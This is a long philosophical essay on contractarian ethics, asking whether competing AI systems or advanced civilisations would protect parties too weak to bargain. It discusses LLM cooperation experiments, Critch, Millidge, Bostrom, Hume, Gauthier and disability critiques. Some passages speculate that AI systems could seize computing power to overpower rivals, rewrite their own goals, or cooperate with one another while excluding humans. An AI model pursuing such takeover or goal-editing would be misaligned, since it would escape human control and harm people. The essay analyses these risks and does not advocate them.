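If a model cooperates because people in its training text praise cooperation, its behaviour is weak evidence of what self-interested agents would do. There is good evidence that a prompt's wording strongly affects how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but played an erratic mixture when the moves were called Circle and Square. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's cap trade, over ten rounds, and found that changing only the format of the agents' persona descriptions in the prompt could lower cooperation by 76 percentage points.

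Some models also cooperate when they have little incentive to. Gao and Raffo (*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, 2026) told small open models that their partners would keep changing, which makes it harder to punish a cheat. People cooperated 28.5% of the time under such conditions, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

An experiment could separate the two causes by varying the words and the incentives independently. Half the agents would choose between Cooperate and Defect, and the other half between Circle and Square. Within each half, the experimenters would vary the chance of another round. With the cap payoffs and perfectly patient players, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 1/2. Agents that respond to incentives should cooperate more above this threshold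 under either set of names. If the habit comes from text, cooperation should differ between the two sets of names but not change at the threshold.

Existing studies include parts of this design. The experiment with Circle and Square also rescaled the payoffs, but without changing the incentives. Kundu and colleagues changed the incentives, and their models responded fairly predictably.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models against copies of themselves, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model started out more cooperative than a greedy player and became greedier with training. Their initial cooperation probably came from the text they had learned from, since it declined with practice at the game. But conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium of a repeated game, and a simple learning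 method may fail to find it, so the result doesn't prove that incentives always favour greed.

### Those outside the agreement

None of these experiments gives a model power over someone who can neither contribute nor retaliate and lets it decide whether that person matters. Borah's peasants come fairly close because they cannot punish the king directly, but they can drain the pool before he reaches it, so he has a selfish reason to keep them restrained. Zhou and colleagues also ran a short game in which parents divided food with infants. Parents devoted to kin gave up nearly all their health in extreme cases, and selfish parents kept the food. But the experimenters had told the parents whom to care about, so the game tests whether models follow that instruction, not whether bargaining would lead them to care.

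### Building agreement into AI systems

Designers could try to make AI systems reason about fair agreements instead of waiting for competition to produce them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, 2025) propose that a system should estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to. They call this contractualism, but they describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each gains, which is the contractarian idea.

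In their formal version, the best arrangement is Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over not cooperating. Finding it can take a lot of computation, so the system chooses a method, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by weighing the expected product against the computation required. A familiar rule is good enough for routine cases. In an unusual case, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission when the colleague can't be reached, it may be worth simulating what the colleague would say.

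Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases about AI agents. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a negotiation gave the intended answer almost every time but wrote the most text. Models that followed rules wrote much less but did badly on the hard cases, and models that chose their own method fell in between. The researchers chose the intended answers by the standard of mutual benefit, so the test measures how well models apply that theory, not whether the theory is right.

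Nash's formula, which picks the division with the largest product of shares, can protect the powerless if the designer counts them as parties. Suppose Ada and Ben can produce 90 points together, and Cara can contribute nothing. If only Ada and Ben count, each gets 45. If Cara counts too, all three get 30. Any division that leaves her with nothing has a product of zero, so she in effect has a veto, which she could never have won by bargaining. But she gets a share only if the designer counts her, and Ada and Ben have no self-interested reason to want that, since each would lose 15 points.

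Models can already reason in contractarian terms when told to, though unevenly. *MOREBENCH* (2025) includes 150 moral dilemmas, each with expert-written criteria for reasoning within one of five theories. A language model judged how well the written reasoning of 14 other models met these criteria. The models averaged 65.9 out of 100 for Kant's ethics, 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's contractarianism. Scores ranged from 27.3 to 72.2 for Gauthier's theory and from 41.3 to 72.0 for Scanlon's contractualism. The researchers suggest that the highest-scoring theories may do better because they are more common in academic writing or because of how companies train their models. Either way, the ranking reflects what models have learned from people and isn't evidence that competing agents would arrive at one theory rather than another.

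## Arguments that advanced civilisations would reach the same norms

Even perfect cooperation among language models would be weak evidence about agents with no human past. Several recent writers instead reason from what any civilisation would need to survive and grow. If they are right, civilisations from different planets, or AI systems with very different designs, would arrive at some of the same norms.

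### The answer that everyone would expect

Suppose you have arranged to meet a friend in Paris tomorrow but haven't agreed on a place or time, and the phones are down. Many people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because they would expect their friend to expect them there. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such obvious meeting points, which game theorists now call *Schelling points*. Critch (2026) applies the idea to moral questions in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*.

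He imagines putting a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" to members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. They must pick one of the two answers, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common one. They have no shared history to go on, only a general knowledge of what helps civilisations last. "Bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, other things being equal. Critch argues in five steps that they would choose it:

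1. Any being or group that makes plans needs fairly stable control over some resources. Stealing upsets that control, so most civilisations, weighted by population, probably have some norm against it.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly holds stealing to be good. Its members would have to spend heavily on guarding their resources from one another, and long-term plans would often fail.
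3. The case for "bad" is short and general, while the case for "good" needs special assumptions. Intelligent beings who think about the question would notice this difference.
4. Each of them wants to match the others and expects the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the safer answer. Knowing that the others reason in the same way makes it safer still.
5. So "bad" is the answer that this population would most often give.

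The method depends on what the respondents have in common. One reader of the essay, who had lived in Paris most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini chose the Eiffel Tower when this reader asked in English and the square when they asked in French. Critch accepts that questions about sex or gender, which involve details of human biology, are harder for this reason, but he thinks that any civilisation would understand theft, killing and trade.

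He distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it, which makes his conclusion weaker than it may sound. He has known communities where everyone would have predicted that the agreed answer about sex before marriage was "bad", although most members were having it. A norm could be the cosmic answer even if 99% of the population ignored it. The argument therefore shows at most that civilisations could name the same norms, which is not enough to establish the convergence claim.

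Critch adds some reasons to follow these norms. A civilisation that does so has more potential partners, avoids the harm of hostile relations, and looks less like a threat that others should contain. He thinks norms could even hold between civilisations that never make contact, an idea he calls *acausal normalcy*. They could reason about one another through arguments and proofs, much as two FairBots do, without simulating each other. But these are the same reasons that lead constrained maximisers and tit-for-tat players to cooperate, and they apply only to beings whose cooperation or hostility makes a difference.

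### Whom the norm against stealing protects

Critch defines stealing as "violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination", without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He deliberately leaves out stable predation and parasitism because he wants a norm that almost everyone could agree on. Under this definition, a farmer who collects a hen's eggs every morning doesn't steal from her, because she can't negotiate and his visits are predictable. The clause about expectations may also leave out some people. If an empire has taken a tenth of a province's harvest every year for a century, everyone expects the next collection and plans for it, so it might not count as stealing.

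Critch answers the complaint that this definition "bakes in" the conclusion by saying that the starting argument has to be almost trivial, since very different minds must be able to expect one another to find it. He is interested in how the expectation of agreement produces more agreement. This is a fair defence of his claim about what the respondents would answer, but it does little for the justification claim, because the definition already determines which victims count.

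A commenter suggested that a civilisation that lives by raiding would find the question about stealing unnatural, because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. Asked about each separately, civilisations might easily agree that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replies that theft between groups is theft on a larger scale, with the groups as the members. A society of groups, too, does better if its members trade than if they rob one another, so the argument applies again at each level, and even raiders could work this out. He concedes that if the question were which of the two kinds of theft is better, the answer might be stealing from outsiders.

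This reply works where the groups have something to gain from one another. Two trading empires both lose if they raid each other's ships. But an empire loses little by robbing a people who have no ships, no weapons and nothing it can't take by force. The two groups hardly form a larger society that a norm against theft could preserve.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that the norm is universal even within civilisations. People who program with AI agents routinely shut down one that has gone wrong and give its resources to another. A civilisation might consist of countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence. Asking permission before taking resources would only waste their time, so they might approve of stealing or have no use for the concept. Critch answered that he only stipulates, within a thought experiment, that everyone is trying to answer the same question, and doesn't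 assume that real civilisations care about it. This stipulation protects his argument from Dai's objection but makes it less useful for predicting how real civilisations would behave.

A third commenter asked about beings that can feel but have no power, and proposed that the cosmic answer would be to exploit them. Critch disagreed, though he was less confident than he had been about stealing. He speculated that any being might become powerless, and would therefore want a norm against exploiting sentient beings without mercy, as a kind of cosmic insurance. Like the subsistence guarantee in Moehler's theory, such insurance has little appeal for a civilisation that is sure it will stay strong.

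Critch also thinks it reasonably likely that someone is observing our world from outside, or that humanity's descendants will meet aliens, and that these observers or aliens would judge us by how we treat sentient life. That would give even the strong a selfish reason to be merciful, provided those judging them care about the powerless. The commenter was not reassured, because no observer has stepped in on Earth so far.

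### Competition as a source of kindness

Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, that human values came out of competition. He is answering many people's fear that the same kind of competition among AI systems would wear away every value that doesn't help them survive. A group whose members help one another beats individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Groups also have to deter cheats, and anger and envy move people to punish them. Human societies then turned these drives into ideals they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice. Many other mammals show affection too, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

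He doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. The table lists the six conditions that he considers necessary and how AI systems might change them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What AI systems might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | One system could become far stronger than the others |
| Gains from cooperation | Trade pays better than fighting | Systems with a single fixed aim may have little to trade |
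| Cheating and deception to prevent | Many values exist to deter them | Systems that can read one another's internal states may make both impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories could strengthen this |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements | Direct exchange of internal states could strengthen this |
| Limited computing power | Agents need simple rules such as "don't steal" | Systems could calculate each time whether cheating pays |

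AI systems might also merge instead of trading, which would leave no separate parties for norms to govern.

Equal power matters most, because an agent strong enough to ignore all the others doesn't need their cooperation. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any single rival but much weaker than all of them together, which leaves room for coalitions. *Part III* of an essay on morality as cooperation notes that three to five weaker animals can bring down even the strongest alpha male, and that a person who kills another can't take over the victim's abilities. But AI systems may be able to overpower all their rivals combined more easily than people can. A country that conquers another gains its land and industry, and if an AI system could seize computing power in the same way, each victory would make the next one easier.

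The condition about computing power affects whether the agents would really care about one another. Agents that can't work out exactly when cheating would benefit them do better with a firm rule, and evolution can build in that rule as a feeling. One commenter on the talk objected that rules learned for their usefulness are easy to drop. As a child he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him well. An AI that cooperated on the same basis would turn on its partners once circumstances changed, and he would not call that friendship. Human affection often outlasts any benefit from it. The powerless need this kind of affection, but a system that can always recalculate would benefit least from having it.

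Even sincere friendship among AIs might not extend to humans, who could end up in the weaker position that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has warned about. Another commenter wrote that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. Someone who appears to be Millidge conceded in reply that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans".

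### Agents that rewrite their goals

People can't easily choose what to care about, but an AI system may be able to edit its own goals. It may have a reason to if other agents can see those goals, at least in part. A system that wants only to make paperclips would ordinarily expect to make fewer of them if it stopped wanting to. But suppose it needs a partner who fears betrayal. If it visibly comes to care about keeping its word, it gets the partnership and may make more paperclips than it otherwise would. This also avoids the problem that Selma raised for Gauthier, because the system will want to do its part when the time comes.

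Competition could push such changes much further. Many equally advanced systems might need scarce resources to survive, and each might be able to see how much weight the others give to being a good ally. A system that gives this 61% of its concern would look safer than one that gives it 60%, so it would get better deals. If losing a few deals is fatal, every system has to match the others, leaving less and less weight for its original aims until almost none remains. The systems could agree to stop raising the weight they give to being a good ally, but each would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The survivors might all want nearly the same things, whatever they wanted at the start.

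The survivors would converge on whatever goals lead other powerful agents to treat them well, and these goals would have hardly any moral content. They might include honesty towards allies, but also a taste for revenge, which deters attackers, and stubbornness in bargaining. If two parties must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that is visibly unwilling to accept less than $80 will often get that much. None of these traits gives a system any reason to spare the powerless, and a system that spent resources on the powerless would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. The convergence claim could therefore be true of these systems even if the justification claim was false.

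Competing systems might not converge on a single type. When two aggressive systems meet, they waste resources fighting, so a stable population could contain both aggressive and passive ones, like the greedy and modest players in Skyrms's cake game.

Humans could benefit if an AI system took on some concern for them early, while they could still switch it off. If that system later joined alliances that blended their members' goals, a little of that concern could spread and last. This protection would still depend on humans having once been powerful enough to bargain for it.

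### Norms set by the powerful

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers what would follow if very powerful agents already had norms of their own. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whichever beings' preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Its members might share norms because advanced societies develop along similar lines, because they deal with one another directly, or because each adjusts its choices to what it predicts the others will do.

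Bostrom argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms, and to build any superintelligence so that it respects them. The prudential reason is that our own fate may depend on it. The moral reasons vary with one's view of ethics: such norms might be part of what morality is, newcomers might owe the host some deference, as guests do, and the host might know more about right and wrong than we do.

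In one of his examples, a passenger in a sleeping compartment leaves the window open because the others asked him to, although he is strong enough to overrule them. The example is persuasive, but it shows a strong party holding back for the sake of weaker ones. Humans would be the weaker party beside a cosmic host, so they would need the host to show the same restraint, and it would have no prudential reason to do so.

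Bostrom leaves open how much each member's wishes would count. Each civilisation might have one vote, or each unit of energy, or the more powerful might have more votes, and he advises against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. If votes follow energy, the norms reflect threat advantage between civilisations. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) argues that norms persist because several agents expect one another to comply. It calls a rule "domination, not a norm" if the rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it.

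The same essay gives reasons to doubt that cosmic norms would form. Messages between distant civilisations take so long that many encounters would in effect happen only once, which removes the repeated dealings that make tit for tat work. Civilisations could instead cooperate by predicting each other, but this requires them to reason in similar ways, so the case for it weakens as they become less alike. Some may not want to influence anyone. They might hide from possible enemies, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient.

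### Compromise without agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that advanced societies would agree on values even after long reflection. People with different values now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once such goods are abundant, they argue, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their differences will matter more. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases, but one's ideal future could be nearly worthless to the other.

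Apparent agreement can also result from pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after the US government pressed the church hard to end it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much past moral progress came from groups that spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

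They are more hopeful about *moral trade*, in which people with different values each give up something that matters more to the other. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, he can start recycling in return for her no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, a majority with conventional values could keep the Milky Way while a minority that wanted to create as much happiness as possible took the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

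Trade can help even beings that have nothing to trade. If most people don't care about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could offer them something in return for doing so. This works only if the minority has something the majority wants and the majority doesn't ask for too much. Trade also achieves less when both sides want unlimited amounts of the same thing. For example, two groups that each want to devote every galaxy to a different god can hardly do better than divide the galaxies between them.

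Threats could undo much of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. The animals are in danger because he cares about them, since Alice could not extort anything by threatening animals that nobody cared about.

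MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, if bad outcomes weigh more than good ones. For example, if resources used for harm do 20 times as much bad as the same resources could do good, carrying out threats using 5% of all resources would outweigh the good that the other 95% could achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to trade. But the same technology could also make threats more credible. Ada's threat to burn Ben's barn would be more believable if she had already handed the decision to a machine whose instructions could not be changed. A legal system could ban such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all parties would accept one, and those who expected to gain by threatening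 others would have reason to refuse. If only a few people held power, it would also be less likely that any of them cared enough about the powerless to bargain for them.

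## Hume's weaker creatures and the conquered

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined that humans lived among creatures who were rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we took.

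This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. He thought people may seize whatever can save them after a shipwreck, because rules of property have no use then. He considered rules protecting the creatures useless too, since breaking them would never cause us trouble. But such rules would be extremely useful to the creatures, so Hume must mean useless to the strong.

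In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume named only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) thinks Hume added rough equality of power because he was thinking about women. Men might have agreed among themselves on women's special duties of chastity. She also points out that people can have rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weaker creatures could not rely on protection, though the strong might still choose to protect them.

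### When force pays better than a deal

Most weaker parties can resist a little, so the strong have to compare force with cooperation. Let C be what a strong party gets by cooperating with a weaker one, F what it could take by force, and K what the weaker party's resistance would cost it. If the strong party cares only about its own gains, it prefers to cooperate only if

C > F − K

If the strong party gains 3 from cooperation (C) and 6 from force (F), it will prefer cooperation only if its losses from resistance (K) are more than 3. Sabotage and escape add to K even without open battle, because the strong party must pay for guards and repairs. For Hume's creatures K is 0, so the strong would prefer force even if cooperation gave them 5.9.

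The weaker party can try to raise C by accepting worse terms. If cooperation would produce 8 in total and K is 1, the strong party must get more than 5, which leaves less than 3 for the weaker one. This is another case of threat advantage. If cooperation would produce only 5 in total, the weaker party couldn't make an acceptable offer even by giving up everything. As a party gets weaker, it therefore gets worse terms and eventually no deal.

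Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, argues that when contractarians exclude a being, the reason is this kind of weakness. Under what Eggers calls the *power condition*, others have reason to include a being only if it can do something they want to prevent or secure. This condition is harder to meet than the requirement of agreement, which critics often blame because infants and animals can't sign a contract. Modern contractarians rely on a hypothetical agreement, so one can ask what a being would accept even if it can't speak.

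The German contractarian Peter Stemmer adds that a being must have interests and be able to control its behaviour. According to Eggers, the second requirement follows from the power condition, because a being that can't control its behaviour can't reliably offer anything. Hume's creatures have interests and can reason, so only their weakness excludes them.

### Big and Little

Suppose two men, Big and Little, can each create either one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they help each other, each gets two happy days instead of one. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Big cares only about himself, and Little can't resist. Here C is 2, F is 3 and K is 0, so Big burns him, even though cooperating would have left them both better off than working alone.

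If Little becomes less useful and can give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big will burn him for 1.2. If Little can give less than one, Big does better by working for himself than by trading, and will burn Little for anything more than the one day Big could have created alone. If Big's duties come only from bargaining, Little's protection shrinks as he becomes less useful, and he has none if he can offer nothing, even though he can suffer just as much and wants to live just as much as before.

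### Conquest

Hume applied his example to real cases. He thought animals were plainly in the creatures' position. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine" that Native Americans were in the same position, and that Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" towards them.

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his 1989 book *Theories of Justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry suggests reading Hume's conditions as an account of when moral constraints are effective in practice. He finds that, read this way, they explain a great deal, including how groups have treated weaker ones they had little reason to fear. Victorious armies have traditionally killed, raped, enslaved and robbed the people they defeated, and European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia.

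The inequality also suggests how the treatment of a people might change. A new colony may depend on its neighbours for food and be too small to defeat them without heavy losses, so both C and K are high and a treaty suits it. As more settlers and soldiers arrive, the colony needs its neighbours less and has less to fear from them. It may then break the treaty even if its members' moral views haven't changed. Hume described a more hopeful change, in which the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies find it useful to deal with one another.

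Barry's examples fit the explanation well, but a proper test would also include cases in which the strong held back or gave up an advantage, perhaps including the abolition of slavery. Barry was also struck by people's "seemingly inexhaustible capacity" for inventing justifications for cruelty, from religious doctrines to "scientific" racism, which raises another difficulty. Conquerors who felt no moral constraint would have had less need of such doctrines. At least some of them probably recognised a duty to their victims that did not depend on the victims' power, and wanted a reason to ignore it.

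### Agreements among the dominant

Such doctrines can also help a dominant group stay united. Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* argues that men have had an implicit agreement to maintain their power over women, similar to Charles Mills's racial contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both contracts have moral, political and epistemological terms: members of the dominant group value their own lives more highly than those of the people they exploit, deny them political power, and regard themselves as intellectually superior. Pateman later described a "settler contract" by which colonists took native peoples' land.

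Gauthier uses contract theory to justify norms, whereas Pateman and Mills use it to explain and condemn oppression. But the exploiters they describe still have to keep one another from defecting. An employer might profit by hiring a skilled worker whom his neighbours have agreed to exclude. If enough employers did this, the exclusion would collapse, so the group has to punish members who do it or persuade them that it is shameful.

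Pateman and Mills disagree about whether contract theory can be put to better use. Pateman thinks that contractarianism essentially permits domination. Mills thinks that philosophers can rescue contract theory by starting from existing injustices and asking how people should rationally end them, and he has applied this approach to reparations for slavery. But his version is contractualist, because it protects the excluded by assuming that people are moral equals, which contractarians hoped to avoid assuming.

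### Whom Gauthier leaves out

In a passage that Lehning quotes from *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier wrote that "morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". He meant people who are equally rational, however much their talents differ. In the same book he places animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit. The proviso has the same limit, so it can't protect Little. Gauthier states the idea behind it in terms of "any other persons", then corrects this to "more precisely, of any other co-operator".

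Gauthier also tested his principles impartially, by imagining an *ideal actor* who knows that she has particular talents and aims but not which person in society she is. He argued that she would forbid people to better themselves by making others worse off, because she couldn't allow herself to exploit others without also allowing them to exploit her. She would therefore forbid Big to burn Little.

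Lehning explains that Gauthier needs the chooser to pick what rational people would pick when they know who they are. In this case she doesn't, because Big knows that he isn't Little. Gauthier also has her assume, when choosing the rule, that mutual benefit is possible. That assumption holds for Big and Little, who could each gain a day by cooperating, but not for a Little who has nothing to give.

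### Replies to the objection

Some contractarians accept that the powerless have no moral standing. Eggers finds that Hobbes, Gauthier and Stemmer all confirm this, at least implicitly. They can say that a theory meant to persuade egoists has to work with egoists' reasons, and that wanting a stronger conclusion is not an argument for it. This position is consistent, but it offers the powerless nothing and fails to justify a large part of what people mean by morality.

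A second reply is that weak parties can combine. Suppose there are four villages, each with C = 3 and F = 6, and each can make an attacker lose 1. An attacker who takes them one at a time gets 6 − 1 = 5 from each, which is more than the 3 he would get by cooperating. If all four defend whichever village he attacks, he gets only 6 − 4 = 2, so cooperating is better for him.

The alliance may still fail if he can defeat all four villages at once. He would then take 24 and lose 4, leaving him 20, compared with 12 from cooperating with them all. To deter him, the villages must be able to make him lose more than 12 by fighting together, an average of more than 3 per village. Their numbers alone are not enough, but fighting on ground they know or planning better could also help them.

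The weak can also divide the strong. Hume thought that men, when united, were everywhere strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" through their charm and skill in dealing with men. His explanation is condescending, and he admitted that many nations reduced women to something like slavery. But a member of the dominant group who wants something from the excluded does have a reason to side with them. Neither kind of coalition helps Hume's creatures. Any number of beings who can't resist still have a combined K of 0, and unless they have something to offer, they can't tempt any of the strong to change sides.

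Contractarians also argue that it is irrational to exclude people who could contribute. Suppose a ruling group forces others to work, keeping 6 units of output for itself and leaving the workers 1. If free cooperation would produce 10 units, the rulers could take 7 and the workers 3, which would be better for both sides.

Gauthier thought that this reasoning could also expose exploitation in close relationships, where affection may lead people to accept arrangements they would otherwise refuse. A wife who does most of the work at home, for example, could ask whether she would accept the arrangement if she didn't love her husband. Some feminist philosophers, including Jean Hampton, have defended contractarianism partly for this reason.

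But the argument doesn't show that equal terms are rational for the rulers, who can already take 6 and would get only 5 from an even split. A 7–3 division would reward them for using force, which is what Gauthier's proviso was supposed to prevent. They might refuse even 7, because free workers could organise and later demand 5 for themselves. The argument can still help people who have much to contribute, by showing their rulers that there is something to gain from freeing them. It can't help someone who would add nothing to the total.

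The remaining reply is that bargaining explains only part of morality. Hume himself thought we would have a duty of humanity towards the creatures, even though we owed them no justice. This duty does help someone with no power at all, because it doesn't depend on what she can do for or to the strong. Gauthier can't use this reply without giving up his project of deriving morality from self-interest.

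Hume's version gives the creatures little. We could treat them gently and still take their land, because they would have no right to it. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, calls replies that give some beings a lower status *differential inclusion*, and rejects them for that reason. He would instead count as equals everyone with whom we can share goals, including children and many disabled people who can't make rational agreements. Hume's creatures would probably qualify too, since they can reason. But Cook's proposal is a form of contractualism, and Big has no wish to justify his conduct to anyone.

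Humanity also restrains only people who are moved by it, and it may fail easily, as in Hume's own example. He writes that Europeans who felt sure of their superiority over Native Americans abandoned both justice and humanity toward them.

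## People who need care and people not yet born

Suppose Cara was born with a severe intellectual disability. She needs care that costs 50 units a year, and she will never be able to produce more than a few units herself or threaten anyone. Unlike Hume's imaginary creatures, people like Cara exist in every society. Critics of contractarianism argue that a theory of justice that leaves them out must be wrong.

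Two of the best-known critics are the philosophers Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that theories about contracts between independent adults overlook the fact that everyone depends on others for part of their life. Her main target was Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), she thought even the most generous reading of his theory left out people "within relationships of dependency", including carers. If Cara's mother gives up paid work to look after her, she has less to trade and can't easily walk away from a bad offer, so a bargain is likely to neglect her interests too.

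Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, traces the problem to the idea that rough equals cooperate for mutual advantage. She would start instead from what people are able to do and be, and secure a minimum of these capabilities for everyone, whatever they contribute. Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, draws on her work to explain why Cara's case is harder than those of women and racial minorities. Men and white people excluded these groups partly because of false beliefs about their abilities, which evidence can correct, but Cara may really lack the abilities a bargainer needs.

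Most disabled people are not in Cara's position. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, counts people as vulnerable if they need more than they contribute. Many disabled people contribute a great deal, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did, and others could if employers and builders removed the obstacles. A contractarian has a reason to pay for a ramp that costs 10 units and lets someone produce 30 more. But he has no such reason to pay for the ramp if it costs 40, or to pay for Cara's care, which will always cost more than she produces.

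### Insurance

The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would agree to provide for disabled people. They know that they or people they love may become ill or disabled, so they have reason to set up an insurance scheme that gives a decent standard of care to anyone who needs it.

Suppose each of 99 healthy people has a 1% risk of needing care that costs 50 a year. An insurance scheme could cover them for a premium of 0.5 a year each, which is the average cost per person. Anyone who would rather lose a small amount for certain than risk losing 50 has good reason to pay it. Cara is already certain to need the care, so her premium on the same basis would be 50. If the others admit her without charge, they must raise another 50 between them, which roughly doubles their premium to 1, so each of them does better in a scheme without her.

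The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection in general terms. Becker's scheme works only if everyone agrees to equal premiums without knowing who is already disabled, and a contractarian has no clear reason to accept this condition. A contractualist could argue that nobody can reasonably reject equal premiums, but would then have to explain why the same argument doesn't require compensation for every kind of bad luck.

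Parents could buy the insurance before their child is born, when nobody knows whether the child will be disabled. This seems to me the best version of Becker's idea, because couples who expect to love their children would have a strong reason to join. Cara would then get care because her parents had paid for it. But she would have no claim if they had not joined, and the contractarian can't assume that parents care about their children.

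### Trust

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, think the trouble comes from picturing the social contract as a bargain. They point out that legal thinking came to be dominated only in the nineteenth century by the idea that each party to a contract must get something in exchange. Earlier law required only a good enough reason for the agreement. They see the social contract as a way of building trust. "Disabled people who cannot bargain still can trust", they write, and a society with more trust spends less on enforcing its agreements.

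They also argue that people learn whom to trust by watching how others treat those who can't reward or punish them. If Ben looks after Cara well when nobody would punish him for neglecting her, Ada has some evidence that he will not cheat her. In Gauthier's terms, this could help trustworthy people recognise one another.

But neglecting Cara wouldn't show that Ben would cheat Ada. If he is one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, he could ignore Cara and still keep his agreements with Ada. Beaudry similarly distinguishes two kinds of trust. Business partners need to predict each other's behaviour, whereas someone like Cara trusts that her carer has her interests at heart. A society could have plenty of the first kind of trust without the second.

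Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would justify the resources that care requires, because people without disabilities can build trust too. Disabled people also vary in temperament, like everyone else, and some are not especially trusting. She raises a similar objection to counting the love that dependants give their carers as a contribution. People whose survival depended on making a carer feel loved would be in a poor position to complain if the carer abused them.

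### Cooperation among those who can cooperate

The philosopher Cynthia Stark repairs Rawls's theory rather than Gauthier's. Rawls assumed that all citizens cooperate fully throughout their lives, and he postponed the question of those who can't. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) separates two questions that this assumption conflates, who has claims of justice and how cooperators should divide what they produce. People have claims of justice because they are persons, whether or not they cooperate. Reciprocity matters only to the second question, so Cara's inability to reciprocate doesn't cancel her claims. In an earlier paper, Stark proposed dropping Rawls's assumption when his imagined representatives write a constitution, so that they could provide for disabled citizens.

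Self-interested bargainers can't adopt this repair, since they recognise no claims that exist before the bargain. Even within Rawls's theory, the repair may not cover Cara, because some people with the most severe intellectual disabilities probably lack the capacities he expected of persons, such as forming their own idea of a good life. Silvers and Francis reply that many people with severe cognitive disabilities can work out such an idea with a helper, but their reply still leaves some people out.

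### A game in which neglect is costly

Peter Vanderschraaf's answer stays closest to self-interest. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that critics wrongly assume a *contribution requirement*, under which only those who can and do contribute are owed a share. A society might require people to contribute only if they can. In his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), he uses a repeated game to show that self-interested people could keep such a rule. As Eriksson describes it, the game works like this:

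1. In each round, chance pairs the members and gives them their roles. Some are active, either as providers or as recipients, and others are inactive and can only receive.
2. Each provider produces a good, say 10 units, and offers part of it to their partner. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the whole good. An inactive one can't do anything.
3. Everyone starts out innocent. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty.
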